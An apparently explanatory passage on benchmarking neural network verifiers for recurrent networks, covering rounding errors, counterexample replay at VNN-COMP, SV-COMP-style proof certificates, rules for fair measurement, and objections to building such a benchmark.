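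The claim about the rotating pair has a finite horizon because a computer has to round the weight $1/\sqrt2$. The rounded matrix may stretch distances very slightly, and over millions of steps this stretching could make a claim with an unbounded horizon false.

For larger instances, an RNN could read truth values for the $v$ variables of a SAT formula, one per step. Its $v$ recurrent units would pass their values along a chain and after $v$ steps hold the last $v$ inputs, and the output layers would evaluate the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no sequence of any length reaches the target. If it is satisfiable, some sequence reaches the target at step $v$. Most of the difficulty would lie in the output layers, so these instances would be a weak test of how well a tool handles recurrence.

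### Replaying a counterexample

A refutation can be checked by running the reported sequence through the original network. In 2026 the VNN-COMP organisers ignored the outputs that tools reported and recomputed them with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. The input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the recomputed output violated the claim exactly, any tool that had reported a proof lost points. A counterexample whose output violated the claim only within the $10^{-4}$ tolerance did not count against other tools' proofs.

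The program version matters because computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change a result. Manino and colleagues give the example of $x/(1+|x|)$, which always rises with $x$ in exact arithmetic but in 32-bit arithmetic falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.000003$.

In an RNN, each rounding error carries into the next step. A contracting network shrinks these errors, but other networks can amplify them, so a single output tolerance doesn't suit every network and horizon. Claims with a clear margin are a safer choice. The threshold 1.9 leaves a margin of at least 0.025 at steps 4 and 5.

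With a threshold of 2, rounding can make a true claim appear false. If every input is 1, the state is within $10^{-4}$ of 2 from step 15 on, and in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 2 at step 25. A tool could submit that input sequence as a counterexample and pass the replay. Under VNN-COMP's rules, the tools that had correctly proved the claim would then lose points. A threshold of 2.1 avoids this problem.

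### Certificates for "proved"

Replay can't check a proof. SobolBox, another VNN-COMP entrant, samples a network's outputs and reports "proved" if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. Its developer says these verdicts are unsound, but the organisers credited it with 204 of them in 2026 and recorded only two incorrect results.

SV-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers of ordinary software, has a stricter system. Beyer and Strejček's *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* describes the 2025 competition, in which every task came with an expected answer. In many categories, a tool also had to submit a witness, a file with evidence for its verdict. The witness describes how the program fails if the tool found a violation, and typically contains loop invariants if the tool found a proof. Separate programs called validators then tried to confirm or refute each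 witness.

A verifier earned 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correct refutation, but only if at least one validator confirmed the witness. It lost 32 points for a false proof and 16 for a false alarm. The organisers also tested the validators, using 103 handcrafted witnesses and the witnesses that verifiers had submitted for wrong verdicts. A validator had up to 15 minutes of processor time to check a proof, the same limit the verifier had to find it, but less memory.

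The system has a gap for neural networks. SV-COMP did not require witnesses for proofs in its floating-point category, so a tool only had to match the expected answer.

An RNN is a loop, so an invariant can serve as its certificate too. To prove that the one-neuron state stays below 2.1, a tool would submit the interval $[0, 2]$, and a validator would confirm that it is an invariant. For a claim about a fixed number of steps, the certificate could be a list of sets, one per step. The intervals $[0, 1]$, $[0, 1.5]$, $[0, 1.75]$ and $[0, 1.875]$ prove that the state stays below 1.9 for four steps, and the validator can check each interval with a single update.

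Tools that split neurons into cases need a different certificate, one that lists the cases and, for each case, the multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. Suppose the claim is that the one-neuron state cannot reach 1.6 at step 2. If the neuron is active, adding half of $h_1 \le 1$ to $x_2 \le 1$ gives $h_2 \le 1.5$. If it is inactive, $h_2 = 0$. Both contradict $h_2 \ge 1.6$. The validator only has to multiply, add and check that no case is missing, all of which it can do in exact arithmetic. However, the certificate can become very large, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

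Zhou and colleagues note that existing tools produce checkable proofs for feed-forward networks, but that the technique is specific to a particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

Publishing certificates could have clarified the disputed RnnVerify verdicts, because another verifier could have checked the constants behind each proof. A partial test, which ACT applies to its own bounds, takes less computation. It runs sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the computed limits. One value outside them shows that the bounds are wrong.

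### Rules for measuring

In published comparisons, the ranking of two methods often changes with the number of steps. A fair test would therefore vary both the number of steps and the perturbation size, and report the results for each combination. With 25 inputs, ten step counts and ten perturbation sizes, each tool would need 2,500 runs per network, or up to 69 hours at 100 seconds per run. Binary search can reduce the number of runs, because a claim that holds for one perturbation size also holds for every smaller one. For each input and step count, finding the largest size at which a tool can prove the claim then takes at most four runs instead of ten, provided that the tool also succeeds at every smaller size.

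Varying the difficulty in this way also avoids bias in how designers choose instances. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen timed α,β-CROWN on 10,000 claims per network, then drew instances from four bands of running time. These instances cover a good range of difficulty for α,β-CROWN, but different claims may be hard for other tools.

Results for ReLU, tanh, LSTM and GRU networks belong in separate tables, since the cell type affects which methods apply and how loose their bounds are. If a tool doesn't support a cell type, it should be marked as unsupported in the table instead of as failing on every instance. Training all four types on the same data with the same number of units helps make the cell type the main source of differences in the results.

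A fair comparison would also report each kind of failure separately. VNN-COMP scores an "unknown", a timeout and a crash alike, but more time may help after a timeout, while an "unknown" after two seconds usually means that the method is too coarse. Ladner and colleagues also count wrong verdicts together with missing counterexamples. The newcomer Agate has 955 entries in that combined column, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A count of false proofs alone would be more useful.

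Running times are comparable only on instances that both tools solve. Suppose tool A solves three instances in 1, 2 and 300 seconds, while tool B solves the first two in 3 and 4 seconds and fails on the third. A averages 101 seconds over the instances it solved and B averages 3.5, although A was faster on both shared instances. A comparison must also report how many instances each tool solved, because shared instances tend to be easy.

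Startup time can also distort comparisons of fast methods. Startup time in VNN-COMP ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, while star sets took only a fraction of a second on many of the speaker-recognition claims.

A simple baseline such as SuperSimple would show which instances are too easy. In 2026 it solved 149 of 150 instances in a malware-detection benchmark, so that benchmark can hardly separate good tools from basic ones.

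### Objections to building such a benchmark

Constructed instances may not resemble trained networks, and the SAT ReLU results support this objection. NNV proved none of the 50 true claims there, while CORA proved all of them, yet NNV finished one place higher overall, partly because it entered more benchmarks. Constructed instances are therefore a poor basis for ranking tools by performance, but much better for finding errors. Zhou and colleagues compare them to the artificial inputs that software engineers use to cause crashes. A comparison also needs trained networks, with certificates in place of known answers.

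Developers can also tune their tools to a fixed set of instances. Every claim in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench was false, as Kaulen and colleagues state in their competition report. A developer who knew this could avoid every penalty by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version also includes claims that several tools proved, but its counterexamples are no longer well hidden. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, refuted 45 of the 60 claims.

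For formula-based instances, organisers can draw new thresholds, weights and scalings after the teams have submitted their tools. SV-COMP instead publishes its tasks so that teams can find and fix bugs before the final run. Manino and colleagues report that, in the year after they released the first version of their collection, most software verifiers improved dramatically on neural network code. Some of that improvement may come from tuning to the published instances, and measuring how much would require fresh ones.

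The hardest objection to answer is that few people may need verified recurrent networks. The apparent lack of recurrent proposals at VNN-COMP is consistent with this. Formula-based instances are easy to produce, and the organisers have published their evaluation platform, so a research group could run a small comparison on its own server. But developers would spend time on recurrent networks only if someone wanted to use the results.
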